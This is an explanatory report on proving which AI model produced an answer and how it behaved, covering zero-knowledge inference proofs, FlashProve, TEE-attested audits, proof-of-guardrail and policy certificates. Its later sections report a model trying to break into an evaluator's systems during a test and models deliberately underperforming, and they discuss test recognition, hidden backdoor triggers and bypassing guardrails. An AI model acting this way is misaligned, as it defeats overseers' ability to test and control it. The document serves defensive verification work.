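I know weights W such that Commit(W) = C and F(W, x) = y

Here C is the published commitment, x is the prompt and y is the answer. F is the public description of the model's layers, their sizes and the order of the operations.

### From decimals to a finite field

Proof systems calculate in a *finite field*, which for a prime number p consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Results wrap round at p, as hours do on a clock. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9, and −1 is the same as 100. This arithmetic is exact, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result, and the rounding differences that complicate re-execution don't arise.

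Weights and activations are decimals, so the provider first multiplies them by a scale factor and rounds to the nearest integer. With a factor of 256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95. The prime has to be large enough that no sum wraps round. For example, a sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 67 million, which is well below any 31-bit prime.

This conversion is a form of quantisation, so the proof applies to a whole-number version of the model, which may occasionally answer differently from the original. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) name the conversion as one of two main difficulties in proving inference, because it adds work and can reduce precision. The other is the large number of steps, such as softmax, that are not simple sums and products.

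### Catching a wrong matrix product

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. Take p = 101, a matrix of activations A and a matrix of weights B, with a semicolon marking the start of a new row:

A = (3 5; 2 7)

B = (4 1; 6 8)

C = AB = (42 43; 50 58)

A verifier can check C without multiplying A by B. It waits until the prover has sent C, picks a random vector r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. For r = (20, 9):

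Br = (4·20 + 1·9, 6·20 + 8·9) = (89, 192) = (89, 91)

A(Br) = (3·89 + 5·91, 2·89 + 7·91) = (722, 815) = (15, 7)

Cr = (42·20 + 43·9, 50·20 + 58·9) = (1227, 1522) = (15, 7)

The results agree. If the prover had sent 44 instead of 43, the first entry of Cr would have been 1236, which is 24 in this field, and the verifier would have rejected the product.

Let E be the difference between the false product and the true one. The check misses the error only if Er is zero. At least one row of E, (e₁, e₂), has a nonzero entry, say e₂. For any value of r₁, exactly one of the 101 possible values of r₂ makes e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ equal zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1 in 101. In a field with about 2^128 elements, the chance is below 1 in 10^38.

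Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes only about 50 million. r must be chosen after the prover has committed to its answer, because a prover who knew r in advance could choose an error that r cancels out.

### The sumcheck protocol

The random-vector check requires the verifier to have B, which the provider wants to keep secret. The *sumcheck protocol* reduces what the verifier must know about the weights to a single number.

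It treats a matrix M as a function of its row number u and column number v, each 0 or 1, and extends the function to every value in the field:

M(u, v) = (1−u)(1−v)·M₀₀ + (1−u)v·M₀₁ + u(1−v)·M₁₀ + uv·M₁₁

At the original row and column numbers, the function gives the matrix's entries. Everywhere else it mixes all four, so changing one entry changes the value at almost every point. The rule for multiplying matrices still holds:

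C(u, v) = A(u, 0)·B(0, v) + A(u, 1)·B(1, v)

With the matrices above, the protocol runs like this:

1. The verifier picks a random point, u = 4 and v = 5, and calculates C(4, 5) = 17 from the claimed product.
2. The prover sends a polynomial, g(k) = A(4, k)·B(k, 5) = 75k² + 21k + 11.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 17. The two values are 11 and 6, so this holds.
4. The verifier picks a random k, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 45.
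5. The prover supplies A(4, 10) = 38 and B(10, 5) = 57. Their product in this field is 45, as it should be.

If C(4, 5) is wrong, the prover can pass the third step only by sending a false polynomial. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at most at two points, so checking at the random k exposes the false one with probability at least 99/101.

The verifier now has to confirm the two numbers from the last step. B(10, 5) = 57 comes from the weights, and the prover shows that it is consistent with the published commitment. A(4, 10) = 38 comes from the activations, which are the output of the previous layer, so the prover and verifier repeat the procedure for that layer. They work backwards through the model until they reach the prompt, which the verifier already has.

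This layer-by-layer method is the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Shahabi writes in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* that it suits neural networks because they are deep stacks of layers, which older proof systems handled badly. Larger matrices have more terms in the sum over k, so they need more rounds. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds.

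### Rounding, softmax and the choice of a token

Sumcheck handles sums and products, but a model also has to round, calculate exponentials and pick the highest score. The prover uses *lookup tables* for these operations.

The model has to round constantly, because multiplying two numbers that both have a scale factor of 256 gives a result with a factor of 65,536, and the model must divide that result by 256 before it continues. Suppose the result is 12,345. The prover supplies a quotient of 48 and a remainder of 57, and the proof covers the equation 12,345 = 48·256 + 57. The proof must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 255, or the prover could choose a false quotient and make up the difference with the remainder. The prover does this by showing that 57 appears in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 255.

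The prover handles softmax similarly, using another table in which each row holds an input and its exponential, rounded to a whole number. It shows that every pair it used is in the table, then proves the additions and divisions that turn the exponentials into probabilities. To prove that a token had the highest score, it can show that subtracting any other token's score from that token's score never gives a negative number.

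A model needs millions of lookups, so the proof checks them together. Let f₁ to fₙ be the values the prover looked up and t₁ to t_N the entries in the table, with m_j counting how often the prover used entry t_j. The verifier picks a random β and checks, again by sumcheck, that

1/(β + f₁) + … + 1/(β + fₙ) = m₁/(β + t₁) + … + m_N/(β + t_N)

If a value is not in the table, it adds a term to the left side that has no match on the right, so the two sides are equal for very few choices of β.

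### One file instead of a conversation

In all these checks, the verifier picks random values after the prover has sent something. A provider with many customers cannot go through this exchange for every answer. It can instead use the *Fiat–Shamir* method, hashing everything it has sent so far and using the hash as the next random value. The provider can't steer the outcome, because changing any earlier message also changes the hash. The resulting proof is a file that anyone can check at any time.

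Adding random masks to the numbers in the file hides the weights. The result is a *zkSNARK*, a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked without interacting with the prover. Researchers apply the same tools to training runs, test scores and lists of revoked credentials.

### How the cost fell

Early systems relied on slow general-purpose provers or on tricks that worked for only one type of network, according to *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024). ZKML (2024) was one of the first systems to prove a language model's computation, taking about an hour for one pass through a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. zkLLM (2024) used a GPU to prove a pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

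In 2025, zkGPT cut the proving time for GPT-2 to under 25 seconds. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepProve* that zkGPT proved only a single token and that zkLLM concentrated on particular components such as softmax. DeepProve covers every token of an answer. Proving the generation step by step would take a great deal of computation, so the system starts from the finished text, as re-execution does, and proves that the model would have produced it. It proved 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 when several machines shared the work. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

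In August 2026 the company Attestable announced $20 million in funding and wrote that others had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* compares this announcement with the company's technical post, which labels its figures "alpha results". On one H100 GPU, Attestable's system proved 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single text of 16,000 tokens. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 MiB in size, and verification took less than 0.7 seconds. The company did not name its proof system or publish a security analysis, the total proving time or the memory required. It had also released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the tests, so the reported speeds are unverified.

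| System | Model | Hardware | What it proved, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | CPUs | One pass, about an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One GPU | One pass, under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPUs | One token, under 25 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | One machine | Whole answers, 174 tokens per minute |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | One machine | Whole answers, 86 tokens per minute |
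| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 | One text of 16,000 tokens, 53 tokens per second |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | One H100 | Batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, 110 tokens per second |

Proving is clearly getting faster, but the rows differ in too many ways for their ratios to measure the progress exactly. A talk described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) called real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible "in coming years". One GPU can already prove 110 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, although each batch takes several minutes to finish.

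### FlashProve

Researchers from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare built FlashProve, a research prototype with open code. They introduced it in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The fullest account of its technical report is 孙's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026).

The provider prepares a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes on one GPU. This commitment serves for about 16 million requests (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), and each customer downloads about 6.5 MB of data for it once. For every request, the provider then records each matrix product, rounding step and non-linear operation, and proves that these steps used the committed weights and followed the rules. The proof hides the weights, the activations and the choice of experts (described below), but not the model's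 architecture.

Three design choices make this affordable for so large a model:

- *Proving only the active parts.* Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of its expert layers, a small network called a router sends every token to one of 128 groups of weights, or experts, and one further expert processes all tokens. Only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters work on any one token, and the proof covers only those. It also has to establish that the router's choice was correct, or the provider could pick an expert that gave a more convenient answer.
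- *Loading the weights in pieces.* The weights take up 232 GB, far more than the 80 GB on the GPU. They stay in the host computer's memory and pass through the GPU a segment at a time.
- *Proving requests in batches.* All requests in a batch share the data that ties the proof to the weights. One proof on its own takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request. The system accepts batches of up to 64, but its documentation warns that these are unreliable on an 80 GB card.

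The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt, and showed that it was the committed model's highest-scoring choice. That would be weak evidence for the hospital, since a cheaper model could have written everything after the first token. Another version of the test checked every token of the reply and took no measurably longer, because the pass calculates scores at every position anyway. Its speed was 39.1 tokens per second when only reply tokens are counted.

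The proof for a request is 18.78 MB. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on one. An office computer can therefore check it nearly as well as a server. 孙 cites VerInf, an earlier open system for the same model, which took about 14.3 hours on a small desktop machine to prove a pass over 1,000 tokens. Its proof was 93.6 GB and took another 17.7 hours to check. The hardware and the task were different, so only part of the improvement is due to the method.

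### What FlashProve costs and where it stops

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times as much at the highest load tested. The baseline was vLLM running an 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100s. According to 孙, the 72-fold figure compares proving with prefill, the fast pass in which a server processes a text, so the ratio to the total GPU time for serving would probably be lower for long answers.

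These figures replace several older ones, some of which were outdated and some careless. Papers on verifiable inference still describe proofs as thousands of times slower than inference, which was true of earlier systems on large models. noze also points to a widely cited white paper that put the overhead at around 1,000 times, although the two timings printed beside that claim give a ratio of 75.

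Even so, few providers would pay 72 times the normal cost for every answer, so the hospital can ask for proofs of a random sample, as with re-execution. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 requests would take one H100 about 46 minutes, and the hospital could check the proofs in about an hour and a half. The hospital can pick the requests after it has the answers, even though picking them that late would defeat some activation checks. A provider that used a cheaper model can't later prove that the real one wrote the text. It could claim to have lost the record, so the hospital should treat a missing proof as a failed one.

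FlashProve is designed for such delayed proofs. The service answers at once, and separate hardware later repeats the calculation and produces the proof. The hospital may therefore act on a false answer before it finds out, and the proof comes too late to stop an answer from leaking a secret. Somebody also has to store the prompt and answer until the proof is ready, which may conflict with a promise not to store patient data.

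The limit of 1,024 tokens per request, prompt and reply together, is a more basic obstacle. A long patient record would not fit.

Differences in arithmetic can also prevent a provider from proving an answer it produced honestly. The researchers converted a public 4-bit version of the model to whole numbers, but ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, so the two can choose different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied. If this happened to one token in a hundred, about 63% of 100-token answers would contain at least one mismatch. A provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number model, or the verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, up to a set threshold, as in re-execution.

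### What the machine-checked proofs cover

An error in a proof system can let false statements through, and nobody looking at an accepted proof would notice. In October 2026 the developers of SP1, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly, fixed such an error in one of its verifiers, not in its mathematics. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) explains that a malicious prover could state dimensions for a table of numbers that did not match the numbers stored in the proof, and the verifier might then have approved an invalid computation.

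FlashProve's developers tried to prevent this with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They used it to prove that the protocol has all three properties of a zero-knowledge proof: completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They also wrote a fast verifier in C++, meant for daily use, and a slow one in Lean. A machine-checked proof establishes that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. A hospital could use the C++ verifier routinely and run the Lean one when a lot depends on the result.

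According to Pogorelec, the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and the team does not promise that the three match. People have to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the intended guarantees, which is a large task. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that nearly 400 MB of the code repository, about 95% of it, is Lean, and that Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work from six security axioms set by human experts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, argues that such checks are informative but that readers should run some tests first if an AI wrote the code.

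The prover, the program that generates the proofs, is not formally verified. This matters little to the customer, because a faulty prover may fail to prove true answers but can't make a correct verifier accept false ones. The risk is greater for the provider, because a mistake in the random masks could leak information about its model's weights.

### Cryptographic assumptions and the findings of 2026

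FlashProve relies on the hash function BLAKE2. Its security requires that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and that the hashes are unpredictable enough to replace the verifier's random choices. ZKML, zkLLM and zkGPT also rely on elliptic curves, a type of mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. Some older systems also need a *trusted setup*, in which somebody generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Wang's *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that needs no trusted setup. Two attacks in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) do not affect any of these proofs, since one concerns the signature scheme HAWK and the other a shortened version of the cipher AES. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers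 had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They added that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards builds signatures from hash functions alone, so the statement is indirect evidence that hash-based proofs are still sound. It is unclear whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, because the companies did not say and named no algorithm, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A weakness in elliptic curves could also affect hardware attestation, because Intel's and AMD's chips sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys.

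### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof ties an answer to a commitment, but the hospital still has to find out which model the commitment stands for. FlashProve's commitment covers the weights after their conversion to whole numbers, so it does not match the SHA-256 root of the developer's signed release. To link the two, somebody with the weights has to repeat the conversion and recompute the commitment, using any random values that went into it. The public architecture stops a provider from passing off a model with 7 billion parameters as one with 400 billion. It would not reveal a switch to an older version of the same model, or to one fine-tuned to recommend a certain drug, because the architecture would be identical.

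The input causes similar difficulties. To check a proof, the hospital needs the exact tokens that the model received, including the chat template and the system prompt, or at least a commitment to the system prompt if it is secret. A proof also doesn't show that the patient summary was accurate or that the prompt was sensible. Anthropic suggests that a software company could prove that a model had studied a change to the company's code for a million tokens and found no security flaw. At 39.1 tokens per second, that would take one GPU about seven hours. The proof would still be valid if the company had worded the prompts so that the model was unlikely to find anything.

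A zero-knowledge proof also protects the provider's secrets but not the customer's, because the provider reads every prompt. A hospital that wants to hide patient data from the provider still needs a trusted execution environment.

Finally, a proof can pass even when the answer is false, because a model can run correctly and still produce a confident falsehood. This is the main objection in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026). The paper adds that proofs take minutes per query and need expensive GPUs, and concludes that they are the wrong tool for AI agents that search email or look up records for a user.

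Basu proposes *receipts* instead. Whenever an agent uses a tool, the software around the model records the request, the result and the time, and signs the record with a key that the model can't read. The software then compares the model's text with the record. If the hospital's dosage database returned 75 mg and the model wrote 750 mg, the receipt would expose the mistake, while a zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that the model had written 750 mg. Basu tested the method on 1,800 constructed cases, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The method caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per answer.

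His point about truth is correct, but his points about speed and hardware are dated. A service can answer at once and prove later, and only the provider needs a GPU. The receipts also address a different threat, a model that makes things up, and they assume that whoever runs the software is honest. A cheating provider holds the signing key, so it can sign a receipt for a database query that never took place. Signing and checking use the same secret key, so an outsider who can check a receipt could also have forged it. And a receipt contains no evidence of which model wrote the text.

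Basu calls receipts complementary to proofs and notes that a system could use both. For the hospital, a proof would establish which weights produced the dose, and a receipt would show whether the dose matched the database. The hospital could run the database itself and sign each result with its own key to keep the provider from forging receipts.

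## Proving claims about behaviour: attested tests, guardrails and policies

The hospital chose its model partly because of a score on a medical safety test. Evidence about weights and answers does not show that the model earned that score. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) points out that model cards are the developer's own declarations. It adds that outside audits are of limited help, because auditors often depend on the developer's documents and the developer can choose what to report.

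To make a score checkable, the evidence must link the weights, the test questions, the program that marks the answers, and the result. This is difficult because the provider won't share the weights, and the auditor won't share the questions in case the provider trains the model on them.

### Running the test where neither side can interfere

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both secrets into a TEE:

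1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the marking program.
2. The TEE starts from a public software image and attests to it.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the report, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the TEE can read them.
4. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps malicious code in either upload from tampering with the rest of the system. Only the overall score comes out.
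5. The TEE hashes the model and the test, signs the two hashes together with the score, and publishes the record in a public log.
6. A second TEE later serves the model to customers. It fetches the record, hashes the model that the provider loads, and shuts down if the hash is not the expected one.
7. Each answer comes with a signature over the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

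If the hospital receives a dangerous answer, it can take the signed record to the regulator as evidence that the test missed something. The hospital sees only a hash of the test questions, so it relies on the regulator to confirm that the hash comes from a serious test.

In the protocol's description, the signature in step 5 covers the score, but in the pseudocode it covers only the two hashes. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, anyone who could alter the record on its way to the log could change the score.

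The protocol also lets a TEE quantise the model before the audit and sign a record linking the quantised version to the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could then audit the quantised version and serve the original, treating the audit as an approximation. This is weaker evidence than a test of the served model, because an attacker can exploit the difference between the two versions.

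### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which had no GPU. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, 500 prompts from each of three tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. The 4-bit model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs on ordinary processors, so the enclave did not cause the drop. Rounding may not explain all of it either, because the GPU run also used a different context size. The marking program couldn't read some of the answers, and excluding those raised the enclave's score to 57.4%. In another test, 2.4% of replies were toxic in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU.

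Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 instead of 48, but 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's.) Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price. That estimate looks pessimistic, since others have measured overheads of 1–40% on such GPUs.

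The two runs on ordinary processors used the same model and questions, but their scores differed by four points because the software picks tokens partly at random. A developer who is allowed to repeat the test can therefore publish only the best result, with a valid signature. To prevent this, the auditor can fix the number of runs in the marking program, and the log can record when each audit starts so that a missing result can be noticed.

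### Signed model cards

Laminator applies the same idea to a whole model card. Asokan explains in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that a script inside the TEE calculates a property, and the TEE signs the result along with hashes of the inputs. Separate attestations cover the make-up of the training data, the training run, the evaluation and individual answers. For instance, the hospital could learn what share of the patients in the training data were women without seeing any patient's record.

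Laminator runs on Intel's older SGX technology and handles only small classifiers. Attesting an evaluation added at most 0.35% to its running time. Laminator's 2026 successor, PAL*M, uses TDX and one H100 GPU and was tested on models up to the size of Llama-3.1-8B. With PAL*M, attesting an evaluation added 0.12–2.6% if the test data fitted into protected memory and 0.17–10.11% if they stayed on disk. These percentages cover measuring and signing, so they are not comparable with the enclave's overhead, which includes the move from a GPU to a slower processor.

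Data on disk are slower to attest because the host could swap them after the TEE has hashed them. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, using a hash that doesn't depend on the order of the records. The result doesn't match the ordinary hash a test's publisher would give, so PAL*M needs another attestation to link the two. That step adds about 70% to the running time of the operation, but only once per dataset.

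Laminator's approach can attest any property that a Python script can calculate. A script that measures something flattering but irrelevant gets an equally valid signature, so somebody has to read the script to check what it measures.

### Evaluations without a trusted chip

A provider can also prove its score with zero-knowledge proofs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, the provider proves every answer in the test separately. Each proof contains the same hash of the weights, and anyone can check the proofs and mark the answers. If the hospital later doubts an answer, it can challenge the provider to prove that the answer came from weights with that hash.

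The proof keeps the weights secret but reveals the general type of model. In the simplest version, the model's answers are public, and a competitor could use them to train a copy. The provider can hide the answers with a further proof that reveals only the final score, but this also hides problems that an auditor might have found in them. For example, a face-recognition system can have high overall accuracy but be much worse at recognising women and people with dark skin.

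In the tests, proving one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219 GB key file. A multiple-choice answer needs only one proved token, but at that speed 500 answers would still take 16 days. Newer systems are faster. At the speed of Anthropic's FlashProve, one H100 could prove 500 such answers from a model with 400 billion parameters in about 78 minutes. Tests that require long answers may exceed FlashProve's length limit.

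| Method | What stays hidden | What the verifier has to trust | Largest language model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Weights and test questions | The chip's manufacturer and the attested software | 8 billion parameters, 4-bit | 48 times GPU inference |
| PAL*M (Asokan) | Weights and data | The same, for both CPU and GPU | 8 billion parameters | 0.12–10.11% more running time per evaluation |
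| Zero-knowledge evaluation (*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*) | Weights, and optionally the answers | The proof system and the program that checks it | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token |

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Tests take place before the hospital uses the model. Once the model is in use, many services rely on a guardrail, a separate program that checks prompts, answers or an agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. The customer normally can't tell whether the guardrail is switched on.

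Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, run a guardrail in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The guardrail is open source and sits inside a wrapper program that handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. The TEE measures the wrapper and the guardrail when they load. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so the measurement doesn't cover it. For each response, the TEE signs this measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. If the measurement matches one calculated from the public code, the user knows that the reply passed through that guardrail, but not which model or instructions the agent used.

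The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. When they altered the guardrail's code, the signed report or the reply, verification failed every time. They report an average delay of 34%, though their four measurements range from 25% to 38% and average 30%. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise have been enough, but only about $140 a month.

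Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety, because the proof is equally valid when the guardrail misses something. In their test, one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the code is public, a malicious developer can also practise against the guardrail until harmful replies get through. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so they suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code. They leave the wider community to judge which guardrails are good enough, since few users could assess one themselves.

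Another weak point in the prototype is that Llama Guard 3 ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter. The attested code shows that the wrapper requested Llama Guard 3, but the customer has to trust that someone else's server used it. This is the hospital's original problem again, except that the model someone might swap is now the guardrail. Running the guardrail model on an attested GPU would solve this but cost more.

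### Proving that an action follows a written policy

Some rules are precise enough to check without a model's judgement. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach to each important action a proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails. It doesn't have to trust the agent or know how the agent works.

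The method turns the policy into an expression that equals zero if the action complies and is positive if it doesn't. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)². "And" becomes addition, "or" becomes multiplication, and a check that a number lies within a limit gives 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the hospital lets an agent order drugs under this policy: the patient number on the order must match the prescription, and either the dose is at most 100 mg or a consultant has approved it. The expression is

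(order number − prescription number)² + d · (s − 1)²

where d is 0 for a dose of up to 100 mg and 1 for a larger one, and s is 1 if a consultant has approved the order and 0 if not. For the right patient, a dose of 75 mg gives 0 + 0 · 1 = 0, so the order complies. A dose of 750 mg without approval gives 0 + 1 · 1 = 1, and the system refuses it. With approval, the same dose gives 0 + 1 · 0 = 0. No term can be negative, so one breach can't cancel out another.

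The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the expression equals zero, and can keep the patient's details private. The certificate also records the policy's version and the action, so the agent can't reuse it for a different order. Gabbay gives the mathematics but no measurements, and a version suited to practical proof systems was still in development. He stresses that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one or that the program translating it into equations has no errors.

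Such proofs already run quickly for simple limits. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a $10 million cap without revealing the amount. The agent commits to the amount v and proves that v and 10 million − v both lie between zero and a fixed maximum. For an order of $12.5 million, the second number would be negative, and the proof's arithmetic would convert it to a huge positive number far outside that range.

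A proof of one range check took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check on a single processor core, and it was 608 bytes long. The cap needs two range checks, so a complete proof probably takes somewhat longer, but it is still fast enough for an agent to attach one to every order.

Two precautions matter as much as the cryptography. A governance team signs every rule, because a compromised agent could otherwise register a much higher cap and prove that it complies with that cap. The system also has to refuse any order without a proof and leave no other route to the market.

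Many important rules are not of this kind. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. If a model has to judge that, a proof can show what the model received and answered, but not that its judgement was right.

### Valid proofs about false data

The trading agent can't prove that $12.5 million is below the $10 million cap, but it can commit to a false amount of $7.35 million and prove that this is below the cap. The proof is valid because it concerns the committed number, not the number in the company's records. Gopalakrishna calls this the problem of source integrity and considers it a more serious limit on such systems than the computation the proofs require. In the hospital, an agent could prove that a dose is correct for an 80 kg patient when the patient is a 20 kg child.

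One of Gopalakrishna's two remedies is to put the program that makes the proofs next to the database and have the database sign each commitment, so the agent never handles the number. In the other, a TEE reads the record and makes the proof. The TEE's report contains a hash of the commitment, the rule, the order and a nonce, and the proof depends on a hash of the report. This prevents anyone from combining a genuine report with a proof about a different number.

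He tested this construction with a mock attestation authority whose secret key anyone can work out, so the test shows that the protocol functions but not that it is secure on real hardware. The TEE also has to fetch the record through an untrusted host computer, so the encrypted connection to the database must end inside the TEE. Even when all this works, the evidence goes back only as far as the database, so if a nurse typed the wrong weight, the proof will be based on that weight.

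### Why a proved score is not proved behaviour

Suppose the hospital has an attested record showing that its model answered all 500 questions in a safety test correctly. If those questions are a random sample of what the hospital will ask, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or up to 60 failures a day at 10,000 requests a day. If the hospital's actual questions differ from those in the test, the failure rate could be higher, and the record can't show by how much.

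The model may also recognise the test. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it would do for a real patient. An auditor could look for such suspicions in the model's written reasoning, but this may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Schnabl and colleagues mention the related problem of models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, which matters when a model must score low on a dangerous skill to be released.

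Models also sometimes cheat to get a high score. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The sandbox in an attestable audit should block that route if it has no internet access, but a TEE would still sign a score that a model had obtained by cheating inside the sandbox.

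Asking more questions reduces these doubts but does not remove them. A model can have a hidden trigger, a rare phrase that makes it behave harmfully, and black-box testing cannot rule out every such trigger without trying every possible input.

### What an attested test still rules out

Attestation is still useful because it rules out other failures. As Bicakci argues for grant applications, it can establish that the declared model and scoring rules processed the declared input, and that nobody edited the result afterwards.

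Attested tests would protect the hospital against two real risks. The reseller that sold Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini could not have attached GPT-4o-mini's test record to its answers, because the hashes would have differed. A provider also couldn't send test questions to a better model than the one it serves. Deception would then be possible only if the same weights behaved differently in the test and in use, or if the developer had influenced the test.

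Attestation also makes failures easier to investigate. If the model recommends a lethal dose, neither the provider nor the auditor can claim that the version that gave the answer was different from the one tested. The regulator can add the case to the next test and require every provider to run it.

### How far formal guarantees reach

A mathematical proof about a model's behaviour would cover all inputs of a certain kind, not just a sample. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each transformer picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It has one layer and, by a count of its matrices, about 8,300 parameters, roughly a millionth as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

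The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 trained models. The method is infeasible for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ possible four-token prompts.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check a much smaller set of inputs, with at most three different numbers each, and assume the worst case for the rest.

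| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the model's basic structure | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is fewer than five percentage points lower. Even shorter proofs guarantee much less because they rely on an incomplete explanation of the model. They have to treat whatever the explanation leaves out as noise and assume that all the noise combines in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues identify this as a central obstacle, since worst-case errors grow quickly from one component to the next even when the actual errors are small.

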